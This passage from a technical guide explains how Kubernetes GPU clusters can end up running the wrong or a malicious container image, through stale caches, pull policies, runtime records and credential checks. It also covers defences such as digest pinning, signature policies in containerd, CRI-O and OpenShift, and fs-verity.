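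The tag in the cache may also stay wrong for a while. If an ECR cache checked the KICS tag during the roughly 28 minutes of the attack, it could have served the malicious image for the next 24 hours.

An operator can clean up in this order:

1. Stop new jobs from using the malicious digests, and pin the affected image to a known good one.
2. Search every cache, mirror and node for all the published digests, including those of the index and the platform manifests.
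3. Save the caches' access logs, which can show which machines pulled the image.
4. Turn off sharing between nodes. Otherwise a node that is already clean can fetch the image again from one that isn't.
5. Delete the manifests by digest as well as any tags that point to them.
6. Pull the tag through the cache and compare its digest with the publisher's good one before turning sharing back on.

Automatic clean-up is too slow for removing a malicious image. Distribution and Harbor may keep a copy for a week, and ECR keeps it until someone deletes it or sets a deletion rule. In RKE2, the kubelet's automatic clean-up skips images that an operator loaded from files, so someone has to remove a malicious one manually.

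Docker advised users who found a malicious Trivy digest on their systems to assume that credentials on those systems were compromised. A cache stores images without running them, so if the digest is found in a cache, the machines that pulled the image are the greater concern. The digests in an ECR cache can also mislead an investigator, because ECR fetches every image in an index. A malicious `arm64` image may be in the cache even if only x86 machines requested the tag.

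### When an old copy protects the cluster

A stale cache can also protect a cluster from a moved tag. If ECR had checked the KICS tag an hour before the attack, it would have kept serving the good image until after Docker restored the tag.

Suppose jobs pull the tag often enough that the cache checks it about once every 24 hours, at a random time of day. The chance that a check falls within a 28-minute attack is 28/1,440, or 1.9%, but a cache that fetches the malicious image serves it for 24 hours. The cache therefore makes exposure less likely but longer, and the average exposure over many such caches is 1.9% of 24 hours, or 28 minutes, the same as without a cache.

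If operators delete the malicious image six hours after the cache fetches it, the average exposure falls to about seven minutes. Without a cache, acting six hours later wouldn't have reduced the original 28 minutes.

An operator can make the protection permanent by turning on tag immutability for ECR's cached repository, which stops the cache from updating existing tags. However, the first image the cache fetches for a tag then stays, even if it is malicious or needs a security fix. A pinned digest gives the same protection and lets the team choose which image to keep.

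A daily check also offers little protection against a longer attack. During the four-day Trivy attack, a cache that contacted Docker Hub once a day could easily have fetched a malicious `latest`.

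## Images already stored on the node

A node that has pulled an image before can often start it again without contacting a registry or mirror. This saves a lot of time with a GPU image of several gigabytes, but the stored copy may differ from the image that passed the check. In the laboratory's example, eight of the 64 nodes pulled an earlier build under the tag `v12` before the review. Whether they run that build at 22:00 depends on the job's pull policy and whether the job names its image by tag or digest.

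### Names in the runtime's records

Karp (2024) explains in *containerd internals images* that when containerd pulls an image, it first saves the compressed layers in a content store. It checks the layers, then extracts them into snapshots, from which containers get their files. After that it can discard the compressed layers, so a node may no longer have the bytes that the layer digests were computed from.

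A separate record links the image's name to a digest. containerd's API documentation defines an image as "merely the mapping of a name to a content root". In containerd's source code, each record has a `Name` and a `Target`, which is usually a manifest or an image index. A database layout on pkg.go.dev shows the target's digest stored under the image name.

In containerd 1.7.24, pulling an image by tag creates both the tag name and a name that contains the digest, according to Debian's *helpers.go*. The table shows the records on one of the eight nodes, where `a370…` is the earlier build and `4f9c…` is the approved one.

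| Stored name | Target at first | Target after a new pull of `v12` |
|---|---|---|
| `registry.lab.example/train:v12` | `a370…` | `4f9c…` |
| `registry.lab.example/train@sha256:a370…` | `a370…` | `a370…` |
| `registry.lab.example/train@sha256:4f9c…` | No record | `4f9c…` |

A tag can move on the node as well as in the registry, but only when something on the node pulls or imports an image under that tag. The earlier image stays on disk under its digest until the kubelet deletes unused images to free space.

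containerd identifies each snapshot by a chain ID. For an image's first layer, this is the layer's DiffID, the hash of the uncompressed archive. For each later layer, it is a hash of the previous chain ID and the layer's own DiffID. Two images built on the same base have the same chain IDs for the base layers, so they share those snapshots. Before downloading a layer, containerd checks whether a snapshot with the right chain ID already exists, and if so it skips the download.

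Some add-ons let a snapshot "exist" before its files are on the node. Karp describes remote snapshotters, such as stargz and nydus, which report a layer as present if the registry or another server can supply it, then load the files as the program reads them. GKE Image Streaming, a Google Cloud feature, works this way. A training job on such a node can start within seconds but may still need the remote server hours later, when it first opens a particular file.

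### The three pull policies

Kubernetes has three pull policies, which a user can set for each container in the field `imagePullPolicy`:

- `IfNotPresent`: the node uses a stored image if it has one under the requested name, and otherwise pulls it.
- `Always`: the runtime contacts the registry each time a container starts. It resolves the name to a digest and downloads only the layers that the node lacks.
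- `Never`: the node uses a stored image or the container fails to start.

In kubelet code reproduced by besthub.dev, the kubelet under `Always` pulls the image without first looking for a local copy. Under the other two policies, it first queries the runtime for an image with that name. In an older copy of the code, NTUA MicroLab's *kuberuntime_image.go*, this query returns the stored image's ID or an empty result. The kubelet doesn't check at this point whether the registry now has a different image under the same tag.

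If the user omits the field, Kubernetes chooses a policy from the image name:

| Image name | Default policy |
|---|---|
| `train`, with neither tag nor digest | `Always` |
| `train:latest` | `Always` |
| `train:v12` | `IfNotPresent` |
| `train@sha256:4f9c…` | `IfNotPresent` |

These defaults are based on the assumption that a version tag always points to the same image. A name such as `train:latest@sha256:4f9c…` matches two of the rules, so it's safer to set the policy explicitly.

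Kubernetes sets the pull policy when someone creates the object and doesn't change it when the image name changes. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, a Deployment created with a version tag and later edited to use `latest` keeps the policy `IfNotPresent`, so nodes that already have some version of `latest` keep using it. If a team instead starts a service with `latest` and later pins it to a digest, the policy remains `Always`, and nodes must contact the registry to start new pods even when they already have the right image.

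Pinning at admission can have the same effect. Kubernetes sets the default pull policy before it calls the mutating webhooks, so a job submitted with `train:latest` already has the policy `Always` when the webhook adds the digest. A team that wants pinned jobs to survive registry outages should check the pull policy as well as the image name after admission.

### The policies on 64 nodes

The table applies each policy to the laboratory's job at 22:00. "Earlier" is the old build on the eight nodes, "approved" is the reviewed one, and "new" is the unreviewed one from a possible push at 15:00. The digest rows use the approved digest, and the nodes can reach the registry.

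| Image name and policy | Eight nodes, no push | 56 nodes, no push | Eight nodes, push at 15:00 | 56 nodes, push at 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `v12`, `IfNotPresent` | Earlier | Approved | Earlier | New |
| `v12`, `Always` | Approved | Approved | New | New |
| `v12`, `Never` | Earlier | Fail | Earlier | Fail |
| Digest, `IfNotPresent` | Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Digest, `Always` | Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
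| Digest, `Never` | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The first row is what the laboratory gets by default, since `v12` is a version tag.

`Always` corrects the stale copies on the eight nodes. If nobody has moved the tag since the review, the whole job runs the approved build. But after a push at 15:00, `Always` increases the number of nodes running unreviewed code from 56 to 64, because it fetches whatever the tag currently points to. It also doesn't help if a mirror returns an old digest.

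With a digest and `IfNotPresent`, the eight nodes look for a record named `train@sha256:4f9c…`. They don't have one, so they pull the approved build and leave the earlier one unused. The next time the job starts on those nodes, it doesn't need the registry, which makes this combination the best choice for most training jobs.

`Never` with a digest fails on every node in this example because none has the approved build yet. It is useful on clusters without a registry connection, where an operator loads every image in advance.

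### What `Always` costs

If the node already has the image, the extra lookup transfers only a few kilobytes, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-2535* (2021), a design proposal for changing how nodes reuse private images. The larger drawback is that a container can't start while the registry is unreachable, even if the node has the whole image.

After each failed pull, the kubelet waits longer before trying again, up to five minutes. Suppose one node in the job restarts its container during a short registry outage and has just begun a five-minute wait when the registry recovers. The other 63 nodes may sit idle until it tries again. With eight GPUs per node, that would leave 504 GPUs idle for five minutes, or 42 GPU-hours.

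Delays can also occur while the registry is working, because each kubelet sends only one pull request at a time by default. If another pod on the node is downloading a 10 GB image, a container whose image is already stored has to wait for that download to finish before the kubelet can do the small lookup that `Always` requires. Operators can allow parallel pulls by setting `serializeImagePulls` to `false`.

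An operator can impose `Always` on every new pod with AlwaysPullImages, an admission controller built into Kubernetes. Its main purpose is access control. The registry checks the pod's credentials on every pull, so a pod can't use a private image just because another pod left it on the node. The Kubernetes project recommends the controller for clusters shared by several organisations or teams. For a job already pinned to a digest, the controller adds this credential check and makes the job depend on the registry, but it doesn't change which image runs. It also prevents pods from using `Never` to run images that exist only on the nodes.

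### Images that arrive before the job

Operators of many GPU clusters load large images onto their nodes in advance. One method is to include them in the disk image, the template from which the operator or cloud provider creates new machines. If the template contains `train:v12` as of January, every node created from it starts with January's build. When a node fails in June, its replacement therefore starts with the January build, even if the failed node had been running the current one for months. Under `IfNotPresent`, the replacement uses that copy without contacting the registry.

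According to the Kubernetes documentation, preloading is unreliable if a cloud provider manages the nodes and replaces them automatically, because the new nodes may lack the images. A job that uses the `Never` pull policy then fails on those nodes, even though it works on the old ones.

Another method is a pre-pull job, which runs a short-lived or idle pod on every node so that the kubelet downloads the image before the real job needs it. This adds another tag lookup. If the laboratory pre-pulls `v12` at 20:00 the day before the review, all 64 nodes can run the same build, but it may differ from the one the team approves at 09:00. The laboratory can avoid this and still save time by running the pre-pull after the review and giving both jobs the approved digest.

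Administrators can also load images by hand, from an archive file or with the runtime's own command-line tool. NetApp's *containerd image test*, a copy of one of containerd's automated tests, pulls an image directly into containerd and checks that it is available through the part of containerd that serves Kubernetes. Kubernetes can therefore use images that were fetched without it. The person who imports an image also chooses its name. If an engineer loads a debugging build as `train:v12` on one node to investigate a crash and forgets to remove it, that node will run different code from the others.

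A digest in the job prevents that mistake, but an imported image may have only a tag name in the local records. Options documented in *package image*, the reference for containerd's image storage code, control whether the runtime also adds a name containing the digest. Without that name, a pinned job with `Never` may fail on a node that has the right image, and one with `IfNotPresent` contacts the registry first. Operators of clusters without internet access should test a pinned pod on one node before loading images onto all of them.

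### False records under a digest name

When a runtime pulls an image by digest, it verifies the content before it starts a container. On later starts under `IfNotPresent` or `Never`, it relies on the local record. The source code for both common runtimes shows no second check of the content against the digest in the name.

In containerd 1.7.24, the function `localResolve` looks up stored images. It converts the image name to a standard form, uses the result to look up an image ID, and returns the stored entry for that ID. It doesn't compute a hash or compare the digest in the name with the target's digest.

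CRI-O uses a shared image library, whose lookup code is in Debian's *storage_reference.go*. It works in this order:

1. It searches for an image that has the full requested name, including any digest, among its recorded names. If it finds one, it uses that image.
2. Otherwise, if the name contains a digest, it searches for images with that digest in their records and a name from the same repository.
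3. Before returning the image, it checks whether the requested digest is on the image's list of recorded digests. If so, it reports that digest. If not, it reports another one and returns the image anyway, with no error.

If an attacker created a record on a node named `registry.lab.example/train@sha256:4f9c…` that pointed to a malicious image, a job pinned to the approved digest would start the malicious image on that node. The API server would still show the right digest in the job. Nothing would be downloaded, so no download check could fail, and only a separate check on the node could catch the substitution.

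Creating such a record requires much more access than moving a tag. The attacker needs administrator rights on the node or access to the runtime's control socket, which the kubelet uses to send it commands. Pushing to the registry or controlling a mirror isn't enough. But a user who can create a pod that mounts the socket or the node's disk may get this access through Kubernetes, so an admission policy should reserve such pods for administrators. Anyone who can edit the disk image used to create nodes can also place the false record on every new node.

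An attacker with administrator rights can also change the extracted files in a snapshot without changing the records, so every name and digest remains correct. Because images share the snapshots of common base layers, one altered file could affect several images.

The `Always` pull policy would probably correct a false name, because the runtime requests the digest from the registry and rewrites the record. It wouldn't repair altered files, because containerd doesn't extract a layer again if it finds a snapshot with the expected chain ID.

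An attacker who controls a node can already interfere with the jobs running there. A false record or an altered snapshot extends the damage to later jobs, which may have access to different data and model weights, even after the operator has fixed the flaw that let the attacker in. An operator who suspects that someone had this access needs to rebuild the node from a disk image that the attacker couldn't have changed, rather than just delete the suspicious image.

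### Private images and other teams' pods

A pod can also use a stored image that it has no credentials to pull. Kubernetes' *Image Pull Policy the way you always thought it worked!* describes this problem with two pods on one node. Pod A has credentials for a private registry and pulls an image. Pod B, in another namespace, has no credentials but names the same image and uses `IfNotPresent`. The kubelet finds the image on the disk and starts it for Pod B. Any model weights packaged in the image are then available to every team with pods on that node.

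A Kubernetes issue about this behaviour stayed open for about ten years. Until recently, forcing the `Always` pull policy was the only way to prevent it. The change proposed in KEP-2535 lets the kubelet check a pod's credentials without contacting the registry every time.

The proposal dates from March 2021, and the feature first appeared in Kubernetes 1.33 as an alpha, off by default. In November 2025, *Code Freeze Exception for KEP-2535* (Láznička, 2025) requested extra time to move the feature to beta for the next release, while a bug fix, new metrics and tests awaited review. The feature reached beta in version 1.35 and has been on by default since. The latest milestone in the proposal is version 1.37, dated 26 August (Kubernetes, 2026), but the proposal still lists the feature as beta and gives no version for a stable release.

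### What the kubelet records

The kubelet keeps its records as files on the node, normally under `/var/lib/kubelet/image_manager`. The first pull of a private image goes like this:

1. The kubelet writes a file in the `pulling` folder that names the image it is about to pull.
2. The runtime pulls the image with the pod's credentials.
3. If the pull succeeds, the kubelet writes a file in the `pulled` folder with the image's ID and a hash of the credentials. It also records which Kubernetes Secret, the object that holds the credentials, they came from.
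4. The kubelet deletes the first file. If the pull failed, it deletes that file without writing a second one.

The first file is there in case the kubelet crashes during the pull. Without it, the finished image would look preloaded, and any pod could use it. When the kubelet restarts and finds the file for an image that is now on the node, it marks the image as needing a credential check.

Shortened, a record for the laboratory's image could look like this:

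```json
{
  "kind": "ImagePulledRecord",
  "imageRef": "sha256:…",
  "credentialMapping": {
    "registry.lab.example/train": {
      "kubernetesSecretCoordinates": [
        { "namespace": "research", "name": "registry-login",
          "uid": "…", "credentialHash": "…" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

When another pod requests the stored image, the kubelet compares the pod's credentials with the record. If the hash or the source Secret matches, the pod can start without a registry lookup. If neither matches, then under `IfNotPresent` the kubelet tries to pull the image again with the pod's credentials, and under `Never` it does not start the container. Any pod can use an image that the kubelet pulled without credentials or with node-wide credentials.

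The record has no field showing whether anyone reviewed, scanned or signed the image. Kubernetes' *package pullmanager*, which documents the code in version 1.36, shows that the function that decides whether an image needs a credential check receives only the image name and whether the kubelet pulled it. An image therefore passes the check if the pod has the right password and fails if it doesn't, regardless of whether the image is malicious or approved.

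Credentials can also match a record after they have stopped working. The proposal treats credentials that once pulled an image as valid for that image from then on, and recommends the `Always` pull policy to anyone worried about expiry. If the laboratory withdraws a contractor's registry access but leaves the Secret in the cluster, pods that use it can still start the stored image.

The sources disagree about whether a pod can keep using a stored image after the registry password changes. According to the proposal and the 1.33 announcement, it can if the password changes within the same Secret. The Kubernetes reference page on images states that rotated credentials require another pull. A team that plans to change passwords during a registry outage should test this on its own version of Kubernetes.

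### How credentials can change the image

When a job specifies an image by tag, the credential check can determine which build a node runs. Suppose another team's pods pulled the earlier build onto the eight nodes with that team's registry login. If the researcher's job uses the same login, the kubelet finds a matching record for the earlier build and starts that build. If the job uses a different login, the kubelet requests a new pull of `v12`. The runtime then resolves the tag again, and the eight nodes get the build that the tag points to at 22:00.

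An upgrade to Kubernetes 1.35 could therefore change what a job runs, even though its description and pull policy stay the same. The new build may be the approved one or the unreviewed one from 15:00. If the job contains a digest, a failed match only adds a short registry lookup and can't change the image.

The same lookup makes `IfNotPresent` depend on the registry in cases where it previously didn't. If the registry is down, a pod with credentials new to the node can't start, even though the image is on the disk. Pre-pull jobs are likely to cause this, because operations teams often run them with their own login. Giving the pre-pull pod and the training job the same credentials avoids the extra lookup. Operators can see how often the lookup occurs from the kubelet's counter `image_mustpull_checks_total`, where the result `mustAuthenticate` marks checks that found no matching record.

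### Settings and preloaded images

The four possible values of the kubelet setting `imagePullCredentialsVerificationPolicy` differ mainly in how they treat preloaded images, here meaning any images that something other than the kubelet placed on the node.

| Value | Images that the kubelet pulled | Preloaded images |
|---|---|---|
| `NeverVerify` | No check | No check |
| `NeverVerifyPreloadedImages`, the default | Check | No check |
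| `NeverVerifyAllowlistedImages` | Check | Check, unless the image is on a list |
| `AlwaysVerify` | Check | Check |

By default, any pod on the node can use an image that came from the disk template or a manual import. This exemption doesn't cover an image from a pre-pull pod, because the kubelet pulled it. If an operator instead pulls the same image from the same registry with the runtime's own pull command on each node, any pod there can use it.

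Each entry in the list for the third value is either an image name, such as `registry.lab.example/train`, or a registry path ending in `/*`, which covers every image under that path. Entries can't include tags, so an operator can't allow one version of an image and exclude the others.

When an operator first turns on the feature, including by upgrading, the kubelet has no records and treats every image on the node as preloaded. Under the default setting, all pods can therefore still use private images from before the upgrade. Deleting the folder of records and restarting the kubelet has the same effect. So does turning the feature off and later on again, but only for images pulled while it was off. Kubernetes advises operators who are concerned about this to remove such images from the nodes before turning on the feature. Creating new nodes for the upgrade would also work, provided their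 disk image doesn't include private images.

### The NVIDIA driver

With one GPU driver for Kubernetes, the credential check can stop an approved image that is already on the node. According to the driver's Kubernetes project page, one part of the driver lets GPUs on different machines share memory over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. A controller starts a small daemon, or background program, for this on each machine involved. The driver's kubelet plugin also runs on each of these machines.

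The plugin and the daemon use the same image. In a cluster with a private registry, the plugin's pod had the registry credentials and the pull policy `Always`, so it pulled the image. The controller's template for the daemon included neither credentials nor a pull policy, so the daemon's pod got the default policy, `IfNotPresent`.

Before Kubernetes 1.35, the omission did no harm because the daemon used the copy that the plugin had pulled. With the credential check on, the kubelet found the image but no matching credentials for the daemon. It tried to pull from the private registry without a login and failed, leaving the pod in `ImagePullBackOff`. Jobs that needed shared GPU memory across machines couldn't rely on the daemon.

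The proposed fix adds the missing credentials and pull policy to the daemon's template. Setting the kubelet to `NeverVerify` also gets the daemon running, but it once again lets every pod use every private image on the node. The list of exempt images doesn't help, because it applies only to preloaded images and the kubelet had pulled this one. Giving the nodes their own registry credentials for the driver's image should work with less exposure, since the kubelet lets all pods on a node use images pulled that way.

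## Checking the image on the node and after it starts

The kubelet's credential check lets a pod use a malicious image if the pod has the right password. The container runtime can do a different check, such as verifying a signature each time it pulls an image. Because the runtime also looks up which digest the tag points to, it can check the same digest it is about to download. An unsigned build then fails the check even if someone moved the tag to it while the job was waiting for GPUs.

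### Admission or the node

Kubernetes' *Verifying Container Image Signatures Within CRI Runtimes* (2023) argues for checking signatures in the runtime. An attacker who compromises the admission controller can switch off the policy for the whole cluster, while one who compromises a node can switch off only that node's check. Checks on the nodes also cover pods that bypass admission, such as static pods and pods in exempt namespaces.

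The article concedes that checking at admission is simpler, because one program does all the checking. Admission also refuses bad jobs earlier. In the article's example of a runtime check, the API server reports that it has created the pod, and four seconds later the pod's status is `SignatureValidationFailed`. A runtime check refuses a queued job only after the job has waited for GPUs, as does an admission controller that checks each pod separately. Runtime checks also require the operator to install keys and rules on every node, including replacements, and every node must be able to fetch signatures.

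It makes sense to check images both at admission and in the container runtime. The admission controller can add the digest and refuse most bad jobs at submission, while the runtime enforces a few rules about which keys and registries the nodes accept. Pinning is still necessary with a runtime check, because two nodes that resolve the tag `v12` at different times can pull different builds that both have valid signatures.

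The two sets of rules have to agree. If the security team starts signing with a new key but updates only the admission policy, jobs will pass admission at 10:00 and fail on the nodes at 22:00.

### containerd's verifier plugins

An image verifier plugin is a program that containerd runs before it pulls an image. According to containerd's *Image Verification*, the process works like this:

1. containerd resolves the image name to a digest.
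2. It runs the programs in a plugin folder and gives each one the name, the digest and the descriptor.
3. Each program prints a reason and exits, with code 0 to allow the pull or any other code to block it.
4. containerd pulls the image only if every program it ran allowed the pull.

The simplest useful plugin looks for the digest in a list of approved digests on the node. Another could call a signing tool. The check fails if a plugin exceeds the time limit, which is ten seconds in the example configuration.

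Other mistakes let images through. If the plugin folder is missing or empty, containerd allows every pull, so a new node whose set-up script failed to copy the plugins will run any image. containerd also sorts the plugins by file name and runs only as many as the `max_verifiers` setting allows, 10 in the example, so adding a plugin can cause another to be skipped. An operator can catch both mistakes by trying to pull an unapproved image on each new node before it accepts jobs.

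These plugins didn't work with Kubernetes at first because they depend on containerd's Transfer Service, which Kubernetes image pulls didn't yet use in containerd 2.0 (Karp, 2024, *containerd 2.0 kubecon na 2024*). Version 2.1 made the Transfer Service the default for these pulls, which Karp (2025) describes in *hello containerd 2.1* as groundwork for using the plugins.

Some ordinary settings can disable the signature check. containerd's *CRI Plugin Config Guide* lists seven that make containerd use its older pull method and log a warning. That method probably skips the plugins, since they work through the Transfer Service. One of the seven is `max_concurrent_downloads` in the settings for Kubernetes images, when it is set to anything other than 3. An operator who raises this number to pull a 10 GB image faster could turn off the signature check by accident. Setting the number in the Transfer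 Service's section avoids the problem.

The documentation describes plugins as a check on pulls and doesn't mention images already on the node. Under `IfNotPresent`, the kubelet doesn't request a pull for a stored image, so the laboratory's eight nodes could start the earlier build of `v12` without running a plugin. With `Always`, the plugins should run each time a container starts, but the node then depends on the registry. An operator who installs plugins on existing nodes should also remove the stored images or rebuild the nodes.

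### CRI-O's signature policy

CRI-O has signature checking built in and reads its rules from a file called `policy.json`. This version of the Kubernetes article's example uses the laboratory's repository and a public key:

```json
{
  "default": [{ "type": "reject" }],
  "transports": {
    "docker": {
      "registry.lab.example/train": [{
        "type": "sigstoreSigned",
        "keyData": "…",
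        "signedIdentity": { "type": "matchRepository" }
      }]
    }
  }
}
```

A node with this file accepts signed images from `train` and rejects everything else. A real policy also needs entries for the images of Kubernetes' own components.

The policy also makes CRI-O check more of each download. According to an older article from OpenShift, CRI-O always checks layers against the manifest, but it checks the manifest's own digest only if the job specifies that digest or CRI-O is verifying a signature.

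At first CRI-O checked signatures only when it pulled an image. Since version 1.28, each namespace can have its own policy file. Suppose namespace A accepts any image and namespace B requires signatures. If a pod in A pulled an unsigned image, a pod in B on the same node could then start the stored copy without CRI-O applying B's policy. A Red Hat ticket describes how a malicious user could exploit this by getting an image pulled under a policy that the victim doesn't expect.

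CRI-O (2024) closed this gap in version 1.31, which also checks the signature when it creates a container, though the release notes mention this only for namespaces with their own policy file. In the design proposal *OpenShift Image Policy*, wking (2024) writes more broadly that CRI-O policies verify signatures "on every pod launch". The release notes are more specific, so an operator who uses only the global file shouldn't assume that CRI-O checks stored images again. The operator can test this by pulling an unsigned image, tightening the global policy, and starting a new pod from the stored copy.

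Version 1.31 also fixed a bug that made signature checks fail for images named by both tag and digest, such as `train:v12@sha256:4f9c…`. An older node could reject one of these images even if it was properly signed.

### OpenShift's image policies

OpenShift administrators don't have to edit `policy.json` on each node. According to the documentation for OKD, the community version of OpenShift, an administrator creates a `ClusterImagePolicy` object, and the Machine Config Operator writes its rules to every node. An `ImagePolicy` object does the same for one namespace, and application developers can create one too. If both objects cover the same repository, only the cluster policy applies, so a team can't weaken it or make it stricter for its own jobs.

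By default, if a job identifies its image by tag, the signature must name the same tag. This can stop an attacker who points `v12` at an old approved image that the team signed as `v11`, but not if the team signed both builds as `v12`. The Kubernetes article also shows a signature that names only the repository. Pulling by tag with such a signature requires the looser `matchRepository` rule, which removes this protection.

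Both objects began as a technology preview in OpenShift 4.16 (Wang, 2025, *Verify Cosign bring-your-own PKI signature on OpenShift*). OKD (2025) lists them as generally available in version 4.20 and says a default policy for the platform's own images is already enabled. Red Hat's *Nodes*, however, lists the default policy as active from OpenShift 4.21, as do Red Hat's bug reports. The default policy covers only OpenShift's release images, so a laboratory has to write its own policy for `train`.

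The default policy has caused failures on clusters that use mirrors. The nodes look for signatures in the same mirror as the images, and many mirrors held the images without their signatures. Red Hat links to reports of failed pulls on clusters without internet access, including one with several processor types. In another report, Red Hat warns that a pull can fail even after the upgrade to 4.21 succeeds, for example when a component moves to another node. A laboratory that turns on signature checks for its training image could have the same problem when a replacement node first pulls the image weeks into a run. Copying the signatures to the mirror and testing a pull on an empty node would prevent this.

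wking's proposal also discusses the risk of trusting one signing key. If Red Hat lost that key or an attacker stole it, administrators would have to install a replacement policy and find some way to trust the new key. The proposal also notes that unsigned release images could run during installation, before the policy reaches the nodes.

Talos Linux, an operating system made for Kubernetes, has similar rules in version 1.13. Talos applies the first rule that matches an image name, according to documentation from its developer, Sidero Labs. A broad rule that skips verification therefore overrides any stricter rules below it for the images it matches.

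| Runtime check | When it runs | Image already on the node | Status for Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| containerd verifier plugins | Before a pull | Probably not checked without a new pull | Pulls use the Transfer Service by default since 2.1, and the operator supplies the plugins |
| CRI-O global policy | At a pull | Uncertain, so test it | Built in since 1.28 |
| CRI-O namespace policy | At a pull and, since 1.31, when CRI-O creates a container | Checked since 1.31 | OpenShift's objects for it are generally available since 4.20 |

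### Comparing the running image with the approved one

An operator can also check after a job starts. For each container, the kubelet reports an `imageID` to the API server as part of the pod's status. This command lists the values for one job:

```
kubectl get pods -l batch.kubernetes.io/job-name=train-run \
  -o custom-columns='NODE:.spec.nodeName,IMAGE:.status.containerStatuses[*].imageID'
```

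Init containers have a separate list, `initContainerStatuses`, which the operator should check too.

The `imageID` field usually contains a repository and a digest, despite its name. If containerd pulled an index, the digest is normally that of the index, even though the node runs only one of the images it lists. CRI-O can record both the index digest and the platform manifest's digest. If the runtime has no digest name for an image, such as one an administrator imported by hand, the field may contain the configuration file's digest instead.

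Suppose 48 of the laboratory's nodes have x86 processors and 16 have Grace processors. The job names the index `4f9c…`, which lists the manifest `b81e…` for x86 and `c25a…` for Grace. The x86 configuration has the digest `77d0…`. The security team scanned only the x86 image, so its list of approved digests contains only `b81e…`. The table shows five values that nodes might report. On the fourth node, an old record has led to the wrong image, whose index is `a370…`.

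| Node | Reported digest | Equal to `b81e…`? | What the digest identifies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, x86 | `b81e…` | Yes | The approved manifest | Approved |
| 2, x86 | `4f9c…` | No | An index that lists `b81e…` for x86 | False alarm |
| 3, x86 | `77d0…` | No | The configuration that `b81e…` lists | False alarm |
| 4, x86 | `a370…` | No | The index of the earlier build | Wrong image |
| 5, Grace | `4f9c…` | No | An index that lists `c25a…` for Grace | Nobody scanned this image |

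Nodes 2 and 5 report the same digest, but only node 2 runs an approved image. If the operator stops the false alarms by adding `4f9c…` to the approved list, the comparison will also pass the unscanned image on all 16 Grace nodes. A correct comparison finds the manifest for the node's processor type in the index and compares that manifest's digest with the approved list. The security team can make this easier by saving the index, manifest and configuration digests together when it approves an image. The comparison then works even if someone later deletes the image from the registry.

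A false alarm can also occur when an image has several names. The interface between the kubelet and the runtime, which CRI-O's developers describe on GitHub, allows a list of tags and a list of digests for each image. containerd groups images by configuration digest. If a node has both the gzip and zstd versions of the same build, they may share a configuration, and the pod's status can show the digest of the version the job didn't specify. Comparing configuration digests avoids this false alarm.

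The comparison detects moved tags, stale copies and operator mistakes, but it can't detect a compromised node. The kubelet writes the pod's status, so an attacker with administrator rights on the node can report `4f9c…` while running anything. Even an unmodified kubelet can report the approved digest if the attacker has put a false record in the runtime's storage.

### Continuous checking

Some problems appear only after a job has started. Chainguard gives the example of an image that had no known vulnerabilities at build time but has several six months later. An admission controller won't detect them until Kubernetes creates a new pod.

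Changing a signing key causes similar trouble. Chainguard explains that a container signed with an old key keeps running after the team withdraws the key, but can't start again after a crash. In a long training run, one failed node could then stop the other 63. A monitor that applies the new policy to running pods would list the affected jobs in advance, so the team could re-sign the images or plan a restart. Chainguard also recommends testing a new policy this way before enforcing it.

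Google Cloud's Binary Authorization has a feature called continuous validation, which checks the images of running pods against a policy about once a day. It logs violations without stopping the pods, so one out-of-date scan report won't shut down a 64-node job. But malware can do a lot of damage in a day. An attacker could copy a 400 GB checkpoint in 24 hours at less than 5 MB per second, which may not stand out on a busy network.

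A laboratory can get faster warnings by running its own comparison whenever a pod's status changes. A check on a fixed schedule can miss pods that start and finish between runs, as well as short init containers that prepare data for a training job. Stopping a pod automatically is reasonable when its digest belongs to a known malicious image. If the digest is unknown, a person should probably look first, because an index digest can easily cause a false alarm.

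### Files on the node's disk

The runtime checks layers only as it downloads them, so if someone later alters the extracted files, every signature and digest remains valid. The older OpenShift article states that neither CRI-O nor any other runtime its author knew of could validate these files on disk.

Linux has two features that can detect such changes when a program reads the data. fs-verity protects single files, and dm-verity protects a whole read-only disk or partition. Both use a tree of hashes:

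1. The system divides the data into blocks, usually of 4 KB, and hashes each one.
2. It packs the hashes into new blocks and hashes those, and so on until one block remains. The hash of that block is the root hash.
3. When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it and checks the result against the tree. If the values don't match, the read fails.

A 4 KB block holds 128 SHA-256 hashes. A 10 GB file has about 2.44 million blocks, and its hash tree has four levels of 19,074, 150, 2 and 1 blocks. The tree is about 79 MB, or 0.8% of the file's size. The kernel checks only the blocks that a program reads, so a container can start without waiting for the kernel to hash all 10 GB.

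An attacker with administrator rights can't change an fs-verity file in place without causing read errors, but can replace it with a different file that has its own valid hash tree. A trusted part of the system therefore has to compare the root hash with an approved value. Neither feature protects a program already in memory.

Support for checking container images as they are read is still partial. Google's Container-Optimized OS uses dm-verity for its system partition, which protects the node's own software but not the layers of container images. containerd 2 can turn on fs-verity for the layers it downloads, but containers usually read extracted copies, which this doesn't protect. Its EROFS snapshotter instead stores each layer as a read-only file system in a single file, which fs-verity can protect. An operator who wants this check for training images needs to test it with the node's kernel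 and disk format.

### Images that start before they have arrived

Remote snapshotters such as stargz load layers lazily, so a container can start before the runtime has a complete layer to hash. The runtime instead needs a separate hash for each piece of a layer, linked to the image's digest.

| System | Check of each piece | Link to the image's digest |
|---|---|---|
| eStargz | Yes, unless the operator turns it off | The manifest contains the hash of a table that lists the pieces' hashes |
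| Nydus | Optional, through the setting `digest_validate` | The image contains a metadata file with the pieces' hashes |
| SOCI, from Amazon | Yes, unless the operator turns it off | Version 1 stores the hashes in a separate index, and version 2 links that index to the image |
| GKE Image Streaming | Google doesn't publish the format | Customers have to rely on Google's service |

In version 1 of SOCI, someone could attach a different index to an image without changing the image's digest. Version 2 prevents this, but converting an image to version 2 produces a new digest, so a team should convert the image before reviewing it.

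If a piece fails its check, the program gets a read error, possibly hours into a run. This is safer than running altered code, but a job that can't tolerate such errors should download the whole image first. Karp (2025) notes that lazy loading also works for image volumes in containerd 2.1, so the same applies to model weights packaged as an image.

Lazy loading can also interfere with containerd's verifier plugins. The stargz snapshotter, which loads eStargz images, needs extra information about each layer. Operators used to provide it by setting `disable_snapshot_annotations` to `false` in the Kubernetes image settings, but that is one of the seven settings that switch containerd 2.1 back to its older pull method. containerd's guide shows how to provide the same information through a different setting that keeps the Transfer Service in use.

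### Confidential containers

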